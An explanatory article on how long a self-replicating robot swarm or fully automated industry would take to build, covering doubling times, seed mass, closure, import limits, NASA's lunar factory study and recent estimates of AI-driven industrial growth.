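# How long it would take to build a self-replicating robot swarm, and which assumptions decide the answer

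## What a self-replicating robot swarm is, and how its build time is calculated

A self-replicating robot swarm is a set of machines that together can make every machine in the set. Given raw materials and energy, the set makes a second set, the two sets make two more, and the number of machines grows exponentially. Nobody has built one. Engineers have proposed such swarms for mining the Moon and settling the solar system, and AI researchers now ask whether ordinary industry would start to behave like one if AI and robots did all its work. Their estimates of how long a swarm would take to build vary widely, largely because they assume different starting equipment, final sizes and copying speeds.

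In most serious proposals, a self-replicating robot swarm is a network of mines, refineries, workshops and robots that can reproduce the whole network, although no single machine copies itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes a lunar factory with four main subsystems. One digs up and refines raw material, and another turns it into parts. The parts then go either to a production plant, which makes useful goods, or to a "universal constructor", which assembles another factory.

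Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on work from the same study, describe the machinery of a related design. Mining robots strip soil from a circular pit. Paving robots melt soil into basalt slabs for a foundation, chemical plants extract the useful elements, casting and laser-cutting shops make parts, and assembly robots fit the parts together under a canopy of solar cells. The mining robots only dig, haul, tow and level ground, and the rest of the factory makes more of them.

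The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts. The machine follows instructions on a tape, picks out the parts it needs, joins them into a second machine and copies the tape into it. He also proved that self-reproduction is logically possible for an abstract machine on a grid of cells, but the proof doesn't show how long a physical machine would take to copy itself.

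Von Neumann's first machine is given its parts, and Freitas and Gilbreath show how this can make replication trivial. In their example, each industrial robot in a row is finished except for a fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which starts up, so in a sense the first robot has reproduced. A claim about replication therefore means little without the system's closure, which is the share of a copy (by mass, parts, energy or information) that the system can make for itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a strict standard for full closure, under which the factory must make every component of itself and every tool those components require. Human industry as a whole, including its workers, already reproduces itself, but a lunar factory that imports its microchips lacks full closure in matter, and one that takes orders from operators on Earth lacks it in information.

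### The build-time formula

The same sum underlies every estimate, though few authors write out all of it:

> total time = time until the needed AI exists + time to design and build the seed + doubling time × log₂(final mass ÷ seed mass) + time to finish and deploy

The first term is the wait for an AI that can run the system without people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, doesn't predict when AGI will arrive and writes that nobody knows whether it will be in 2030 or 2050. His other numbers apply only after it arrives.

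A design can avoid this wait by keeping people in charge. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) proposes a factory that astronauts direct on site, or that operators on Earth direct remotely if it is on the Moon. However, the crew has to grow with the factory. If the ratio of people to machinery stays the same, a factory that grows a millionfold needs a million times the crew.

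The second term covers the seed, the equipment with which self-replication starts. Shubov, of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, thinks that the part of the factory that shapes metal and assembles machines could alone take hundreds of thousands of expert-years to design. That would take ten thousand engineers decades, or a hundred thousand engineers a few years. Capable AI might need much less time, so the second term depends partly on the first. Shubov declines to give a figure for a factory with no human direction, because nobody knows how long the known difficulties will take to overcome and unforeseen ones may arise.

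Setting up the seed takes time too. Freitas and Zachary allow a year after landing for the robots to lay the foundation and unpack the equipment, and nothing replicates during that year. On Earth, the existing economy can supply the seed gradually. In Binder's essay *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, the economy diverts a fraction of its output each year to a sector run entirely by robots, which reinvests everything it makes. Diverting a larger fraction makes the sector larger at any given time but doesn't change its eventual growth rate.

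The third term covers growth. Doubling time is how long the total stock of machines takes to double. After n doublings, a seed has grown to 2ⁿ times its original mass, so the number of doublings needed is the n for which 2ⁿ equals the final mass divided by the seed mass, written log₂(final mass / seed mass).

The last term is the time for everything the swarm has to do after it finishes copying itself. Freitas and Zachary separate a growth phase from a production phase, possibly with a reconfiguration of large parts of the factory in between. If the products have to work somewhere else, such as in orbit, the term also includes the time to carry them there.

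Adding the four terms assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. Engineers could design much of a seed while AI research continues, which would make the true total less than the sum. The formula also treats the doubling time as constant. If copying speeds up or slows down, the third term becomes the sum of the individual doubling times.

### Replication time, payback time and doubling time

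Writers often quote a single "copying speed", which can mean any of three quantities. Replication time is how long a system takes to make one complete working copy of itself. Payback time is how long a machine takes to produce output equal to what it took to make the machine. The formula uses the third quantity, doubling time, which can be calculated from the other two only with an assumption about how the machines work together.

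If each factory builds its copy alone in one year, and the copy starts work only when it is complete, the number of factories doubles every year, so the doubling time equals the replication time. Freitas and Zachary write this case as T = 1 + log₂N, where T is the time in years, N is the amount of machinery, measured in seeds, and the 1 is the setup year.

But a new furnace can start melting metal before the rest of the new factory is ready. Suppose all equipment starts working as soon as it is built, and all output goes into more equipment. A stock of machines K with payback time P then produces new machines at the rate K/P, so dK/dt = K/P. The solution is K = K₀e^(t/P), where K₀ is the starting stock. The stock doubles when e^(t/P) = 2, at t = P × ln 2, or about 0.69 × P. Similarly, money earning 100 percent interest a year doubles in twelve months if the bank pays the interest once at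 the end of the year, and in a little over eight months if the interest compounds continuously.

Freitas and Zachary derive the same factor differently. They let all existing factories cooperate on the next one, so the first copy takes a year, the second takes half a year, and the third takes a third of a year. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, grows like the natural logarithm of N, so each further doubling takes about 0.69 years.

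The gap between the cooperative and simple-doubling cases widens quickly. With cooperation, Freitas and Zachary calculate a capacity of roughly a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than four billion after eighteen. Their simple-doubling formula, with the same seed and replication time, gives about 51,000 tonnes a year after ten years and 13 million after eighteen. The setup year, which the cooperative formula omits, accounts for a factor of nearly three in the gap, and the shorter doubling time accounts for the rest. The cooperative case is a best case because it requires every available machine to contribute directly to the next unit.

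Real systems grow more slowly than this. Materials sit idle from when a builder commits them to new equipment until that equipment starts producing, a delay economists call a lag. Owners may also want to use some of the output instead of reinvesting it. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of its output.

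A short payback time for one machine is weak evidence about the system around it. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Shubov notes that most industrial machines produce their own mass in goods within a few days. But a machine that has made its own weight in steel pipe is hardly any closer to copying itself, because the copy also needs motors, bearings, electronics and a supply of power.

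The doubling time depends on the payback time of the whole production chain, and the slowest essential part limits how short that can be. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, a later essay in Binder's series, gives a payback time of 1.57 years for an electricity sector made up of present-day solar plants. An economy that runs on such plants cannot double in less than about 1.1 years (0.69 × 1.57), however short its robots' payback time is.

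### A worked example

A swarm that starts from a 100-tonne seed, the figure in the NASA study, must grow a millionfold to reach 100 million tonnes. That takes about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The growth therefore takes about 20 years if the swarm doubles every year, or about 20 months if it doubles every month.

A seed of 100,000 tonnes is a thousand times larger than one of 100 tonnes, so it needs about 10 fewer doublings to reach the same target (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Making the target a thousand times larger adds about 10 doublings. The table gives only the growth term, which excludes the time spent waiting for AI, building the seed and deploying the swarm.

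| Doubling time | 100 t seed to 100 million t (20 doublings) | 100,000 t seed to 100 million t (10 doublings) | 100 t seed to 100 billion t (30 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 1 month | 20 months | 10 months | 30 months |
| 1 year | 20 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 3 years | 60 years | 30 years | 90 years |

The growth term is proportional to the doubling time but only logarithmic in the two masses. If the estimated doubling time is off by a factor of two, so is the length of the growth phase, while the same error in the seed's mass shifts the 20-doubling example by one doubling, or 5 percent.

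Build time grows much more slowly than the target mass. Shubov estimates that about 50 doublings would turn his factory into a Dyson sphere, a vast collection of solar-powered structures orbiting the Sun, with a mass of 10¹⁹ tonnes. Reaching that mass in 50 doublings implies a seed of roughly 9,000 tonnes. A 100-tonne seed would need 56 or 57 doublings, less than three times as many as in the 100-million-tonne example, for a mass a hundred billion times greater. These counts assume that the solar system can supply the material, for instance from a dismantled Mercury.

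Shubov names seed mass and doubling time as the two factors that decide how useful a factory is. He is clearly right that seed mass matters to the startup cost, because the seed has to be launched. Freitas and Zachary chose a 100-tonne seed partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered very roughly that much to the Moon. Seed mass affects the length of the growth phase mainly if a smaller seed also copies itself more slowly or cannot make some of its own parts, and the logarithmic formula leaves out both effects.

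It also assumes that growth stays exponential. Freitas and Zachary report an objection by Taneja and Walsh that identical units filling a flat surface can double only as many times as each unit has sides, because an enclosed unit has no free edge to build on. After that, their number grows with the square of the elapsed time. Hexagonal units could double only six times, far short of twenty. Freitas and Zachary answer that a real factory can leave transport channels open, rearrange its interior or send copies elsewhere. That seems a fair reply for a factory on an open plain, though longer hauls lengthen the doubling time.

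### What the published doubling times measure

Published doubling times range from about a week to a year or somewhat more. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by the Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the shortest case. The longest are for a lunar factory or a fully automated national economy. The figures are hard to compare because they are answers to different questions.

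In their lunar study, Freitas and Zachary started with one year as a trial value, estimated the machinery needed to meet it, and found the result consistent with a 100-tonne seed, though they call their numbers crude. Binder calculates his figure of one year from US government statistics on what each industry buys from the others, assuming that machines do all the work and production methods do not improve.

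*The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates ten days to a month, but for a stripped-down solar power system and the factories that build it. This is the limit that energy supply places on growth, and other parts of the economy, such as chip and robot manufacturing, could keep growth slower than that. For microscopic machines, Davidson and MacAskill place atomically precise manufacturing (building products atom by atom) in a third phase, after robots have learned to replicate without human labour. Shubov's figure for a swarm around the Sun is 50 doublings, and the time this takes depends on the doubling time assumed.

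Today's robot production fits none of these categories. The research institute Epoch AI finds in *How fast could robot production scale up* that production doubles about every three years on average. This figure measures the growth of an industry that is far from closure, since people still run the factories and robots do not build the mines, power stations and machine tools that the factories depend on.

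## The starting equipment and how much of itself it can make

The swarm can't start growing until its starting equipment, or seed, is working, and a seed that can make a larger share of its own parts takes longer to develop. A shipment of simple machines might be ready within a few years, but it would depend on imported parts, and a shortage of them would slow its growth. A seed that could make everything, including microchips, would avoid that limit, but nobody knows how heavy it would be.

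In *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, Gitik (2018) defines a seed as any subset of a self-reproducing colony of machines that can manufacture the whole colony. To find the best seed, Gitik draws a graph with a point for every possible subset and an arrow wherever one subset can make another from the available resources. Each arrow is labelled with the money, energy or time that step requires. A subset is a seed if a chain of arrows leads from it to the full colony, and adding up the labels along the chain gives the total for that seed. The lightest seed may not be the fastest, since it may need more steps.

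In theory, this method solves the problem for any finite colony. But a colony of 100 machines has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to check. The method also requires a complete list of what every group of machines can make, which nobody has for a real industrial system. So engineers have had to guess at a seed and then test whether it could plausibly copy itself.

### NASA's 100-tonne seed

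The 1980 NASA summer study made the guess in some detail. Its engineering section, *Feasibility*, gives the 100-tonne figure for one of the study's two designs, a lunar factory that grows outward from a small disc of machinery. The other design copies itself as a complete unit.

Paving robots account for 12 of the 100 tonnes, mining robots for 4.4, and mobile assembly and repair robots for 4, according to the summary of the study in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016). Together, these robots make up about a fifth of the seed. Most of the rest is stationary equipment.

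The designers calculate the mass of the mining robots from the replication time. To copy itself in a year, the factory needs about 4,000 tonnes of lunar soil, or 0.127 kilograms a second. They assume a round trip of 40 kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour, which takes four hours, and double it to eight because the robots spend half their time on repairs and other jobs. In eight hours the factory uses about 3.7 tonnes of soil, which they multiply by 1.2 to get 4.4 tonnes of robots.

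A factory that copied itself in six months would need soil twice as fast as one that took a year, and therefore twice the mass of mining robots, which it would also have to copy. Doubling every machine in the seed would double both the output and the mass of each copy, so the replication time would stay the same. To shorten it, the designers would have to get more output from each tonne of machinery.

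In the design that copies itself as a unit, each factory makes three copies and then switches to useful products. If it builds all three at once, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories after three generations. If it builds them one after another, there are 326 after nine cycles, compared with 512 if no factory ever stopped copying itself. Stopping after three copies therefore reduces growth by less than one doubling over that period, which seems a small loss in exchange for getting products early.

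The team wanted to prove the idea on Earth first, in four phases that remove human help step by step:

- **Phase A:** a robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from prepared subassemblies, copies its program across and switches the duplicate on. The duplicate must then build a third robot, which the team called the Fertility Test.
- **Phase B:** the robot receives extra parts and also builds useful products.
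- **Phase C:** the robot receives only ingots, bars and sheets, so the system has to make parts, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
- **Phase D:** the system receives only natural soil, ores and minerals.

*Realization*, the study's implementation plan, estimates that the first demonstration of a robot building another robot would take about five years and cost $5–50 million in 1980 dollars. The suggested timeline for the whole programme is 20 years, and demonstrations of the universal constructor, the part that assembles new factories, take up about 16 of them. That is twice as long as the demonstrations of parts production or materials processing.

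Metzger and colleagues argue that commercial industry has in effect carried out the study's technology programme since then. That is fair for robots and 3D printing, which have improved a great deal. But nobody has completed Phase D, which requires a self-replicating factory. The 20-year figure is best read as part of a funding proposal, made before anyone had tried Phase A.

### How much of a copy lunar soil can supply

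The NASA team thought complete closure was achievable in principle but expected partial closure to be more practical in the near term, partly because some elements are scarce on the Moon. American industry commonly uses 84 elements. The team estimated that a lunar factory able to extract all of them would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would have to process enormous quantities of soil to get the rarest ones.

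Freitas and Zachary express this as an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil a factory must process to obtain enough of an element for one kilogram of product:

> extraction ratio = share of the element in the product ÷ (share in the soil × extraction efficiency)

Suppose an element makes up 1 percent of a machine and 0.1 percent of the soil, and the plant recovers 93 percent of it. Each kilogram of machine then requires 0.01 ÷ (0.001 × 0.93), or about 11, kilograms of soil. If the plant extracts all its elements from the same soil, the element that requires the most soil determines how much the plant must dig.

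With the 84-element mix of American industry, full closure takes 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, or almost 300,000 tonnes for a 100-tonne copy. A design restricted to 18 elements needs only 45 kilograms per kilogram, or 4,500 tonnes per copy, which is close to the amount the team sized its mining robots to handle. So the one-year replication time depends on engineers being able to build every machine in the factory from a short list of common elements.

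Near-complete closure takes much less soil than full closure. Freitas and Zachary find that all the mixes they tried pass 90 percent closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. They suggest that stopping at 90 to 95 percent and importing the rest from Earth as "vitamins" may be more economical.

### What importing a few percent does to growth

Importing 5 percent of each copy is a small burden when there are few copies. Later it can decide everything. Let c be the system's closure by mass, so that it must import a share 1 − c of each copy. If suppliers can deliver at most I tonnes of these parts a year, the system can add at most

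> I ÷ (1 − c) tonnes a year

If the swarm imports 4 percent of the mass of its new equipment and can import 100 tonnes a year, it can add at most 100 ÷ 0.04 = 2,500 tonnes of equipment a year. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year reaches this limit in its sixth year. After that, it grows linearly, however many machines it has.

At 2,500 tonnes a year, reaching the 100-million-tonne target of the earlier worked example would take about 40,000 years instead of 20. To keep doubling every year until it reached the target, the system would have to add 50 million tonnes in the last year and import 4 percent of that, or 2 million tonnes.

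The next table uses a much smaller target of 100,000 tonnes, with the same seed, one-year doubling time and 100 tonnes of imports a year.

| Closure by mass | Maximum growth (tonnes a year) | Time to reach 100,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | about 102 years |
| 96% | 2,500 | about 44 years |
| 99% | 10,000 | about 16 years |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | about 10 years |
| 100% | no import limit | about 10 years |

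Raising closure from 90 to 99 percent saves more than 80 years here. Going from 99.9 to 100 percent saves no time, because at 99.9 percent the imports already last until the system reaches the target. The closure a swarm needs therefore depends on how large it has to become. For a few thousand tonnes of lunar machinery, 96 percent may be enough.

The table leaves out wear. If machines last 20 years, a system that can build only 2,500 tonnes a year will eventually use all of that output to replace worn-out machines, and its stock will level off at 2,500 × 20 = 50,000 tonnes. The 90 and 96 percent systems would then never reach 100,000 tonnes.

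Imports could also grow. If launch capacity doubled every five years, the swarm could keep growing exponentially, but in the long run it would also double only every five years. The same reasoning applies on Earth, where the imports are whatever a robot-run sector still buys from the ordinary economy. A factory that makes robots from purchased chips cannot keep growing faster than its supply of chips.

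### Starting with machines that cannot copy themselves

Metzger and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center propose a way to avoid both the heavy seed and the permanent imports. Their first shipment would be too small to replicate itself, but it would make a cruder second generation of equipment, which would make a better third, and so on until lunar industry could produce everything it needed. They compare this to starting with 1700s machinery and working forward to the present, except that people on Earth already know how to build the later machines.

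| Generation | What lunar industry can do | Who controls it | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Make gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells | People, remotely or on site | Complete machines |
| 2.0 | Make crude equipment in larger amounts | People, remotely | Electronics boxes |
| 2.5 | Add plastics, rubbers and some chemicals | People, remotely | Electronics boxes, plus crude local components |
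| 3.0 | Run larger and more complex processing plants | People, with trials of autonomy | 10%, including all chips |
| 4.0 | Build large assets such as the lithography machines that print chips | Robots under close supervision | 5% |
| 5.0 | Make chips and robots | Robots under loose supervision | 1% |
| 6.0 | Make everything | Robots, almost unaided | None |

Freitas and Gilbreath report an old argument against self-replication, that machines can only make machines simpler than themselves. An assembly line can make a car, for example, but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Metzger and colleagues accept a decline of this kind, but only for one generation. In their plan, second-generation equipment weighs 2.5 times as much as the original because its alloys are poor. Third-generation equipment weighs 1.5 times as much, and from the fourth generation on there is no weight penalty.

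The first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. Together the printers produce 4 kilograms of parts an hour. If solar power lets them run 70 percent of the time, they make about 24.5 tonnes a year. A second-generation set 2.5 times as heavy would weigh about 19 tonnes, so the printers need a little over nine months to make the parts for one. This rough estimate leaves out the imported electronics and the time the robots spend on assembly.

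The paper models two main versions of the process. At full speed, the industry needs 41 tonnes landed on the Moon and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots. At half speed, it needs only 12 tonnes landed but ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots, and the large-scale benefits arrive about eight years later. The paper allows about 20 years for the whole process, although its main calculations space the generations only two years apart.

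The paper extrapolates a threefold increase every year after that, a doubling time of seven to eight months. The 12 tonnes are therefore the mass needed to reach closure, and nearly all the growth would come later.

In the half-speed version, the mass of equipment stays around 100 tonnes for several generations. Metzger and colleagues take this as agreement with the NASA study that 100 tonnes is about the right scale for an industry just short of full closure. This is weak confirmation, because the NASA team had picked 100 tonnes as a trial value and the model's plateau results from Metzger's team deliberately slowing down manufacturing.

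Some ordinary engineering assumptions change the results a lot. The main calculations assume that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms an hour, while commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial rate, a generation could take as long as ten years to produce the next one. The paper proposes printing moulds and casting most parts in metal, which should be much faster. Cutting the share of time with enough sunlight to work from 70 to 40 percent reduces growth over the whole sequence by more than a factor of ten. If the robots take three times as long to assemble things, the mass to be launched rises to about 83 tonnes, unless the generations can last longer.

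The plan also relies on a forecast about robot intelligence. Metzger and colleagues borrow a scale from the roboticist Hans Moravec, on which "lizard-level" robots recognise objects by their function, "mouse-level" robots learn from success and failure, and "monkey-level" robots keep a mental model of the world. They expected these levels by 2020, 2030 and 2040. They write in the text that mouse-level robots are enough to finish the process, but their table of generations gives the sixth generation monkey-like intelligence, which they expected ten years later.

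Until robots can work alone, people on Earth would control them through a simulation that accounts for the 2.5-second signal delay. The 12-tonne plan includes no estimate of the cost of those operators or of developing the technology. It is presented as affordable mainly because it needs little launch mass. At the launch prices of the time, getting its equipment as far as low Earth orbit would have cost about $0.5 billion, compared with about $4 billion for a 100-tonne seed.

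### A factory that people guide

Shubov's proposed guided factory relies on human operators and imports for much longer. The factory makes simple machines and parts, and Earth supplies the most complicated machinery. Tens of thousands of computers on Earth would monitor and control the metalworking part of a lunar factory. Shubov expects setup on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid to take about ten years, during which the factory would replicate much more slowly than it would afterwards.

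Shubov gives no seed mass, but his growth stages imply one. After 10 to 12 doublings, the colony has "several million tons" of structure and machinery. If that means about four million, the seed weighs about 1,000 to 4,000 tonnes, well above NASA's figure. His overall count of about 50 doublings implies a seed of 9,000 tonnes instead. The two estimates differ because his separate stages add up to between 55 and 63 doublings. His numbers are more useful for showing the scale of the idea than for setting a date.

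Shubov's argument depends on the factory's doubling time. If the factory doubles in less than a year, it can become a large colony within two decades, but it will grow very slowly if doubling takes many years. He does estimate that a chain of about five machines and robotic assemblers could produce its own mass in finished metal goods in 12 to 20 days, which suggests that shaping metal would not be the slow step.

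Shubov writes that the total payload from Earth could be greater during exponential growth than during setup. He expects local production to make most of the machinery eventually, but until it does, the import limit applies to his factory too.

### Why chips, bearings and motors are the hard remainder

The parts designers plan to import are usually light. A robot's frame weighs far more than its processor, so a factory can reach 95 percent closure by mass and still be unable to make a working robot. Metzger and colleagues find that if a lunar industry never made its own chips, the mass of chips it needed from Earth would grow exponentially as it expanded, and within a few decades they would be too expensive to launch.

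Chips are hard to make because of the equipment they require. A chip plant needs very pure materials, clean rooms and lithography machines, which themselves contain chips, lenses and precise motors. Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment just to put up the buildings that would house electronics production, more than ten times the mass of their first shipment.

Bearings and other precision parts present a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. A 3D printer leaves surfaces too rough for a good bearing, so the part has to be ground and measured afterwards, and grinding machines need bearings that are at least as good. Motors require fine insulated wire and magnetic metal. A factory on Earth can order each of these items from a specialist supplier, but a closed system needs its own equipment to make them.

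Freitas and Zachary give the condition under which this list of requirements comes to an end. Making each part may call for new machines, which contain new kinds of parts, which call for further machines. If each part on the list adds on average k new ones, a design that begins with 1,000 kinds of parts ends with

> 1,000 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − k)

provided that k is less than 1. With k = 0.5 the list stops at 2,000 kinds of parts, with k = 0.9 at 10,000 and with k = 0.99 at 100,000. If k is 1 or more, it never stops. Near 1, a small error in k changes the size of the factory several times over, and nobody has measured it for a complete industrial system.

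Human industry already reproduces itself, so the list of required equipment is finite, but this does not show how small a closed system could be. *Realization* states that the minimum size of a fully autonomous system is unknown and that the designs of the time were quite large. The same is true today, and it matters a lot for estimates of build time, because a seed that needs a chip industry might weigh thousands of times more than 100 tonnes.

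A swarm could reduce the problem by sharing its most complicated plants. Metzger and colleagues would have a single laboratory make chips for the whole Moon, rather than require each unit to carry a full set of equipment. The swarm would then need a second chip plant only when it outgrew the first. This makes growth easier, but the first plant must still be built or supplied.

Designers can also make closure easier to achieve by choosing simpler parts. Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, argues that 3D-printed motors and electronics could make a universal constructor possible. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) describes a lunar machine designed from a list of materials available on the Moon, with its major components 3D-printed from those materials. Simpler parts are likely to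 be heavier or perform worse, so the machine may copy itself more slowly. Metzger and colleagues, for instance, expect early lunar chips to hold fewer transistors than chips from Earth.

### What machines have copied so far

*Feasibility* cites simple self-replicating devices by Jacobson, Morowitz and Penrose from 1958 and 1959, before the NASA study. All of them needed highly specialised surroundings. Penrose's consisted of shaped blocks in a tray. When someone shook the tray, a linked pair of blocks made loose blocks link up in the same way. The device copied only the arrangement of the blocks, and the experimenter supplied the finished blocks and all the energy.

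Industrial robots have long helped to make industrial robots. Freitas and Zachary reported in 1981 that the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc planned a factory where robots would make other robots, with about 100 people supervising. Such a factory makes robots but relies on the rest of the industrial economy for metal, electronics and power.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that began as a project at the University of Bath in 2005, can print many of the plastic parts for another RepRap. People supply the plastic, motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the new printer. In 2022, researchers at MIT worked on automating assembly, using small modular robots that build structures and other robots from ready-made blocks. The blocks come with connections for power and data.

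On NASA's scale, the MIT robots belong to Phase A, and RepRap does a small part of Phase C but not the assembly that Phase A requires. Combining the two would not produce a closed system, because RepRap prints plastic brackets and cannot make the MIT blocks.

Phase D is further off. For a practical starting point on the Moon, *Are self replicating machines feasible* cites a planned 72-kilogram package for extracting water ice and producing oxygen from lunar soil, but NASA later cancelled the mission that would have carried it. A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Design and Optimization of a Self-Expanding Lunar Factory* (2025), combines extraction, processing, manufacturing and assembly in one system and aims for high closure with near-term technology, but the system exists only as a design and a computer model.

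## How fast today's industry could copy itself if labour were automated

Industry already reproduces itself with people's help. If AI and robots did all the work instead, its doubling time would depend on how quickly mines, factories and power stations could produce more of themselves. Governments already publish most of the statistics needed to work this out.

### Two estimates from payback times

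In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast robots could multiply once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies. They assume today's machines and plenty of cheap AI labour, and they call the result a rough research note.

The first compares the value of the buildings and equipment in American manufacturing with the value that manufacturers add in a year. In 2022, they added $2.6 trillion using $5.4 trillion of physical capital:

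> $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

The note prints both amounts in billions, and its summary table inverts the ratio, giving it as value added divided by capital. Its worked examples and its result of "about two years" correctly use capital divided by value added.

The 2.1 years is a payback time, although Davidson and Hadshar treat it as a doubling time. Ignoring wear, the doubling time could be as short as 0.69 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years.

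Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimate a little. The estimate also leaves out the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and the robots replacing workers would cost money too. However, they expect the gain from running automated factories day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots. They also think that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. They put it at "roughly 1 year or less".

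The last adjustment accounts for nearly all of the reduction. It is based on evidence that the best workers today produce about twice as much as the average, and the top firms about three times as much. Multiplying the two would give a factor of six, which Davidson and Hadshar reject as too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly. Even a factor of two is uncertain, since a better-run steel mill may save labour without producing much more steel from the same furnace.

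The second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and, under expert AI direction, gets twice as much done in each, so its work is worth $240,000 a year:

> $100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

The summary table inverts this ratio too. Davidson and Hadshar put the cost of a humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, so the same calculation could give from about six weeks to seven and a half months.

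They consider five months too short because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. The owner might spread that cost over ten years. But if the number of robots doubles every year, the price of the robots has to cover a whole new set of factories within that year, so the factory part of the price rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling time, it rises fivefold.

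Davidson and Hadshar don't say how much of a robot's price is factory cost. If that share is s, the robots break even after T years, where

> 240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − s + s × 10 ÷ T)

T is about 1.1 years if the factory accounts for a fifth of the price, and about 2 years if it accounts for the full price. Their adjusted range of one to two years therefore holds for most plausible shares. They also expect a penalty for rushing construction, because factories now take one to two years to build and a five-month doubling time would mean finishing them in weeks.

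If human mental work makes up half the cost of making a robot, cheap AI would further reduce the estimated doubling time, halving it to about a year or less. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

The main text of the note also puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "a few years". The appendix gives that longer figure just after listing reasons to expect a shorter time: people would help the robots, existing factories could switch to making them, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. Neither calculation supports the longer figure, so about a year is the better summary, although the inputs are so rough that it could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

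### Following the whole supply chain

A ratio for manufacturing alone leaves out the mines, power stations and builders that manufacturers depend on, all of which would also have to grow. The first part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes them by using input-output tables, official statistics on what each industry buys from every other. This analysis is not an independent check on the Forethought estimate, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method.

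Binder starts from a material balance. Everything an industry produces in a year has to go somewhere:

> output = inputs used up by other industries + new equipment + replacements for worn-out equipment + consumption + exports

Steel that goes into a car is an input, for example, and a lathe bolted to a factory floor is new equipment. Binder treats the economy as closed, so exports are zero. For all industries at once, the balance is

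> x = Ax + B(dx/dt) + Dx + c

Here x is a list of how much each industry produces and c is what people consume. The other three letters are tables of numbers, or matrices:

- **A** gives the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
- **B** gives the equipment and buildings each industry must own per dollar of annual output.
- **D** gives the equipment and buildings each industry must replace every year per dollar of output.

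The numbers in A come from the 2017 US tables. These cover 402 industries, and Binder uses the 398 categories that appear both as an industry and as a product. For B, he combines official figures for the value of equipment and buildings with a breakdown into about 60 types of asset. D comes from how much value these assets lose each year, typically 10 to 20 percent for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for buildings. He also adds public roads, water systems and power utilities to the capital stock, since private industry relies on them. This raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

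To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption to zero and looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate g. Then dx/dt = gx, and the balance becomes

> (I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is the output that remains after industries have covered their inputs and replaced worn-out equipment. The right side is the new equipment they need in order to grow at rate g. Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with every industry producing something, and its g is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if all its output is reinvested.

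This is an eigenvalue problem. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix usually changes their proportions, but for a few lists it multiplies every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B is 1/g, and the corresponding list gives the fastest-growing mix of industries.

A toy economy with only two industries, machines and electricity, shows what the calculation does. Suppose that:

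- every $100 of machines takes $20 of electricity to make
- the machine industry needs $50 of machines to produce $100 of machines a year
- the power industry needs $60 of machines to produce $20 of electricity a year
- 10 percent of all machines wear out each year.

The economy therefore needs $110 of machines to produce $100 of new ones a year. Replacements take $11 of those, which leaves $89 for growth. The growth rate is 89 ÷ 110, or 0.81 a year, and the economy doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.81 years, or about ten months.

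If electricity were free, the stock would be $50 and the growth rate would be 95 ÷ 50, or 1.9 a year, so looking at the machine industry alone would overstate growth by more than a factor of two. If both industries ran their equipment for twice as many hours, they would need half as much of it, and growth would rise from 0.81 to 1.72 a year. Growth more than doubles because wear in this example depends on age, not use.

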